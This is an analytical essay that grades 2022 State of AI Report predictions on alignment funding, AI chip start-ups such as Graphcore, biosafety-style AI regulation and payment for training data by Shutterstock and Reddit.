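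The two passages can be reconciled. The chart had only two categories, and Anthropic fitted better under safety than capabilities, but the prediction's word "dedicated" sets a stricter test. By 2023 Anthropic was selling access to its language model Claude and competing with OpenAI for customers. An investor presentation that leaked in April 2023 described plans to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic argued that it had to build leading models to study their risks. Even on that view, much of the money went into capabilities, whereas the prediction was about people worrying that capabilities were running ahead of safety.

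Counting Anthropic also makes the prediction very easy to meet. Anthropic had raised $580 million in a single round in April 2022, less than six months before Benaich and Hogarth published the prediction. The amount they predicted for the whole field was less than a fifth of that.

### Alignment funding without Anthropic

Excluding Anthropic, most of the money came from donors. Benaich and Hogarth had named two main sources in 2022: Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, one month after the prediction. The staff of the foundation's Future Fund, which made its AI safety grants, had resigned the day before. The bankruptcy estate could also try to recover grants that the fund had already paid out.

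Open Philanthropy gave roughly $50 million to AI safety in 2023. Smaller donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, probably added between $10 million and $30 million. The total was therefore probably $60 million to $80 million for a year close to the prediction window. This rough estimate favours the prediction because it includes grants for policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research. New investment in Conjecture and similar start-ups could have added millions more, but probably not enough to reach $100 million.

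The FTX Future Fund had awarded roughly $30 million for AI safety in 2022, and another year at that rate would have brought the total to between $90 million and $110 million. On the narrow reading, therefore, Benaich and Hogarth's prediction was sensible and probably failed because one of the two donors they were relying on turned out to be insolvent. Bankman-Fried's money was just as important on the broad reading, since he and his colleagues had supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million round.

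In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million, about $125 million, for the taskforce that Hogarth later led. This sum alone would pass the threshold if it counted as an investment in a dedicated alignment organisation, but it is hard to describe it that way. The taskforce's first remit included building up Britain's own AI capacity, and its later safety work focused on testing models for dangerous abilities. Benaich did not cite the funding.

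A compromise would be to count only the part of Anthropic's money that paid for safety research. With $60 million to $80 million from donors, Anthropic would have needed to contribute $20 million to $40 million, or 4% to 9% of its May 2023 round. Anthropic had several teams working on safety and could well have spent that much on them.

| What counts | Approximate amount in the window | Over $100 million? |
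|---|---|---|
| All money invested in Anthropic | At least $1.7 billion, from the May round and Amazon's first payment | Yes |
| Donors' grants, without Anthropic | $60 million to $80 million | Probably not |
| Donors' grants and Anthropic's spending on safety | Unknown, but the gap is only $20 million to $40 million | Probably |

"Partial" seems the best grade for this prediction. Funding for alignment work probably passed $100 million, but only if we count a company that was also racing to build more capable models. The publisher graded the prediction a hit and commented that AI safety became "part of the frontier-lab capital stack", which is not the same as funding for dedicated organisations.

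Hogarth had invested his own money in Anthropic as an angel investor, a stake he declared in the 2022 edition. The prediction did not name Anthropic, but the chart in the same edition classed its fundraising as safety money. Hogarth had therefore co-written a prediction that a company he partly owned could fulfil by raising another round. He had left the report before Benaich graded the prediction, and a favourable grade would hardly have changed the value of his shares. If the stake influenced anything, it was more likely the earlier decision to count Anthropic as a safety organisation.

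## Predictions about chip start-ups, biosafety-style regulation and payment for training data

Benaich was right to mark the chip and biosafety predictions as misses. The chip prediction did come true, but nine months late, when SoftBank bought the British chip designer Graphcore for a fraction of its earlier valuation. His decision to mark the training data prediction as correct is more doubtful, because it relies on a deal with the stock image library Shutterstock. Reddit, the example given in the prediction, didn't sign its first such deals until 2024.

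### A chip start-up shut down or sold cheaply

The 2022 list predicted that "reality bites" for chip start-ups, with a high-profile one shutting down or selling for less than half its most recent valuation. Benaich and Hogarth had good reason to expect this. Investors had last valued SambaNova at $5.1 billion, Cerebras at $4 billion and Graphcore at $2.8 billion, a total of $11.9 billion, while NVIDIA's data centre sales alone were running at about $13 billion a year. NVIDIA's chips also appeared in AI research papers 90 times as often as those of the three start-ups and two other challengers combined.

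They first made a similar prediction in 2021, that a large company would buy at least one of Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Mythic, but none did. The 2022 version also counted shutdowns and set a limit on the acquisition price. The 2021 list gives some idea of which start-ups they considered "high profile".

Two of those five got into serious trouble within the window. Mythic, which designed analogue processors that calculate inside the memory, came very close to closing but survived. On 10 November 2022, a month after the prediction, Manners (2022) reported in *Mythic strapped for cash* that the company appeared to have run out of money after raising $165.2 million. Its vice president of engineering had written on LinkedIn that it ran out of funding before earning any revenue, and that he was looking for a job. Four months later, Mythic (2023) announced that old and new investors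 had invested another $13 million and that a co-founder, Dave Fick, would take over as chief executive.

Graphcore's trouble became public just before the grading, when the company filed its 2022 accounts on 4 October 2023. Its revenue had fallen 46% to $2.7 million, and its pre-tax loss was $204.6 million. Graphcore had cut its staff by 21% to 494 and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea. According to DCD's *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive*, the filing warned of "material uncertainty" about the company's survival unless it found new money by May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023) reported that it had ended 2022 with $157 million in cash and short-term investments, which would cover about nine months of losses at the 2022 rate.

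Sales were weak partly because Graphcore had deliberately made its chips unlike NVIDIA's. Developers had to convert their models to run on Graphcore's chips, and few thought it worth the time. The company then decided to run its own cloud service instead of selling hardware, but building one takes a lot of capital. It also hoped to supply a £900 million British government supercomputer, but the government had not chosen it.

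Benaich's statement that no major chip start-up had shut down or sold cheaply was accurate on 12 October 2023. He could have argued for a partial grade because Mythic nearly collapsed, but it found new investors and did not shut down.

### What SoftBank paid for Graphcore

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, announced in July 2024 that it had bought Graphcore. Neither company gave a price. The prediction required a price under $1.4 billion, half of Graphcore's $2.8 billion valuation.

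Every published estimate is far below that. Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal figure of over $600 million, and SiliconANGLE (2024) cited Bloomberg's sources for around $600 million. One Graphcore investor told Jon Peddie Research (*SoftBank buys Graphcore*) that the price was about £400 million, or $517 million. Sources told Sifted (*Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation*, 2024) only that it was less than the nearly $700 million that investors had put into the company. The price was therefore probably 18% to 25% of the old valuation.

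SoftBank's accounts suggest that it paid less than $1.4 billion for Graphcore. SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2024) records a payment of ¥187.9 billion, about $1.2 billion at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the accounts, for control of Graphcore and a solar power company, SBE Global, after subtracting the cash the two companies held. Graphcore could have cost $1.4 billion only if SBE Global had cost nothing and Graphcore had held about $175 million in cash. Neither is likely, since SBE Global owned solar plants and other property worth more than $4 billion and Graphcore was short of money.

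The sale may have been in prospect soon after Benaich published his grades. On 5 December 2023, one shareholder, the investment company Chrysalis, announced a "likely disposal" without naming the business, and it later confirmed in its *Disposal and Liquidity Update* that it had meant Graphcore (Chrysalis Investments, 2024). Chrysalis expected about $56 million, 25% more than the value in its books, and said its place in Graphcore's capital structure had made the result much better than it might otherwise have been. In a sale like this, some classes of share get their money back before others, so Chrysalis's gain doesn't mean that Graphcore sold for a good price.

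The predicted event happened after the deadline, and the State of AI Report gives no credit for late events, so the prediction still counts as a miss.

### Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova

The larger claim that NVIDIA's dominance would crush its challengers has held up less well than the Graphcore sale suggests. NVIDIA did become more dominant, and its data centre revenue reached $10.32 billion in a single quarter of 2023, nearly as much as the combined valuations of the three start-ups a year earlier. But Benaich also reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, had agreed to buy up to $900 million of equipment from Cerebras and build nine linked supercomputers.

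Cerebras filed for a stock market listing in September 2024 and withdrew the filing a year later. In February 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $23 billion, nearly six times the figure in the 2022 edition. Groq reached a valuation of $6.9 billion in September 2025. Three months later NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross. NVIDIA thus absorbed much of a challenger, but CNBC put the deal at about $20 billion, almost three times Groq's latest valuation.

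SambaNova nearly became the prediction's second late success. In December 2025 Intel was negotiating to buy it for about $1.6 billion including debt, or 31% of its $5.1 billion valuation. The talks failed, and in February 2026 SambaNova instead raised $350 million from investors including Intel.

Cerebras and Groq did well largely by offering developers a fast way to run trained models, a market that grew enormously after ChatGPT. Very fast answers from large models were the kind of new use that Benaich had found hard to name in December 2022, but it came too late for Graphcore.

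### What regulation on the biosafety model would mean

In official American guidance, each of the four biosafety levels includes the precautions of the one below it.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing, basic protective clothing and work on open benches |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Trained staff, restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
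| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Deadly microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated building or zone, and showers on leaving |

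Some work with dangerous microbes requires permission as well as containment. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government to keep Ebola or any other federally listed pathogen, and its staff must pass an FBI security check. In Britain, laboratories need the regulator's consent to work with the riskiest genetically modified microbes.

An AI version would combine the two. A regulator would grade models by the harm they could do and require almost nothing from developers of the least dangerous ones. Developers of more dangerous models would have to protect the models' parameters from theft, vet their staff, test for dangerous abilities during training and get permission before continuing.

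The comparison has weaknesses. Biologists usually know which organism they will handle before they start, whereas AI developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. A regulator would have to guess the danger in advance from something measurable, such as the amount of computation, or make labs pause training at intervals to test the model. A virus laboratory also tries to contain its organisms, while an AI company trains models in order to sell access to them. Containment rules cover theft and accidents inside the lab, but deciding whether to release a model is more like deciding whether to approve a new drug.

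Hogarth, one of the prediction's two authors, used both comparisons in an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023. He pointed to the strict controls on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and to the trials that drug companies must run before they can sell a new treatment. Two months later the British government appointed him to lead its AI taskforce. He had therefore argued for something like the biosafety approach and taken public office within the prediction's window, but the prediction required an elected politician.

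### Licences for AI labs within the window

Several elected politicians called for licences. Lucy Powell, a Labour MP and her party's spokesperson on digital policy, told the Guardian in June 2023 that developers should need a licence to build large AI models, and cited medicines and nuclear power as examples. Nuclear regulation, like biosafety regulation, combines containment with permission, so her idea resembled the prediction, but she did not set out graded rules for labs or mention biosafety.

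On 8 September 2023, two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, made a more detailed proposal. Under their framework, companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To hold one, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit the company. The framework did not define danger levels or specify how labs should contain their models at each level.

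Eleven days later, Anthropic introduced such a scale in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled these AI Safety Levels (ASL) loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet of much practical use to an attacker. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level, and it required stronger security and stricter tests before release. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later, and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

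But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy. The company first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which a laboratory under a biosafety law could not have done.

Together, these proposals had every element the prediction needed, but none combined an elected backer with the biosafety model. The miss is fair, because the comparison with biosafety made the prediction distinctive. If any licence for dangerous AI work counted, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would be a hit. Benaich applied a stricter standard here than he did to "developers" in the audio prediction or "dedicated" in the alignment one.

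### How close governments have come since

No elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union appears to have explicitly backed the biosafety model since then either, though some have proposed rules with a similar structure. In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, outlined a tiered licensing system. A developer could release a low-risk model openly, but could offer a riskier one only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

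A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous and how they protect its parameters from theft. These frameworks can use graded safety levels, as Anthropic's does, but the law doesn't require a licence and lets each developer decide how to define the levels.

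The US government has gone further in practice than in legislation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. Like biosafety rules, it makes dangerous work depend on official consent, but officials have intervened at release, and there is no published scale of what developers must do at each level of danger.

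Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in a bill they introduced in September 2026, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Biosafety rules, by contrast, allow research even at the highest level, such as work on Ebola, in a suitable laboratory.

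### Shutterstock as a user-generated content site

Reddit and OpenAI were the prediction's examples of a site and a start-up that might reach a deal. OpenAI's licence from Shutterstock covers images, videos, music and their descriptions. Shutterstock announced it on 11 July 2023, well within the period the prediction covered.

Shutterstock's content is user-generated in the literal sense that contributors upload their own photographs and recordings, but the company is in the business of selling it. Its staff review submissions, customers pay for licences, and contributors receive royalties. OpenAI was one more customer for something Shutterstock had always sold. People who post on Reddit are mostly talking to each other and don't expect anyone to buy their comments. Reddit had to turn those conversations into a product, which was a bigger change and harder to predict.

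Shutterstock set up a fund to pay contributors whose work it licensed for AI training, while Reddit does not share its licensing income with the users who wrote the posts.

The Shutterstock deal was also an extension. OpenAI had licensed Shutterstock's data since 2021 and used it to train its image generator, DALL-E. The companies publicised this on 25 October 2022, two weeks after the prediction, so Benaich and Hogarth had forecast a kind of deal that arguably already existed. Benaich wrote in his scorecard that the licence gave OpenAI "additional" data. The State of AI Report's current scorecard omits that word, and its page of best predictions describes the licence only as a six-year agreement. The deal still counts because a new six-year contract had to be negotiated, but the earlier relationship made it much less surprising.

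"Commercial settlement" could also mean a deal that ends a dispute, and Shutterstock had no public dispute with OpenAI. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in early 2023 for training on its pictures without permission, but the two did not settle within the prediction window. Because the phrase can cover an ordinary licence, this objection is weaker than the one about the type of site.

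A partial grade would fit this prediction best. An AI start-up paid for a large body of material that other people had uploaded, but the seller was a licensing business, and the prediction was about sites like Reddit.

### Reddit's own deals and lawsuits

Reddit began to move in the predicted direction in April 2023, when it said it would charge companies for large-scale access to its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, objected to giving the value of that data to the world's largest companies for free. Thousands of Reddit communities shut temporarily to protest the charges' effect on independent apps, and the charges then took effect in July.

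The first licences followed in January 2024, three months after the grading. Reddit disclosed in its stock market listing documents that it had agreements worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. It announced on 22 February that Google was one of the buyers. Reuters put Google's payments at about $60 million a year for a continuous feed of posts, which Google could use to train models and improve its products.

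On 16 May 2024 Reddit and OpenAI announced a deal that closely matched Benaich and Hogarth's prediction, but it came seven months too late to count. OpenAI gained access to Reddit's live data for ChatGPT and its other products, and agreed to buy advertising on Reddit and help it build AI features. The companies did not disclose a price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a large shareholder in Reddit and had sat on its board, so OpenAI's chief operating officer led the negotiations and OpenAI's independent directors approved the deal.

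Reddit has since sued companies that it accuses of taking the same material without paying. It sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's software had accessed Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped. Reddit's main claims are breach of its user agreement and unfair competition. A copyright claim would have been difficult because Reddit's users own what they write.

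In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that collect web data, alleging that they had obtained Reddit posts by copying Google's search results. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's search engine could find, and that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

Licensing remains a small part of Reddit's business. The revenue category that includes it brought in about $140 million in 2025, around 6% of the company's total. The agreements signed in January 2024 run for at most three years, so the last of them will expire by January 2027 unless Reddit renews them.
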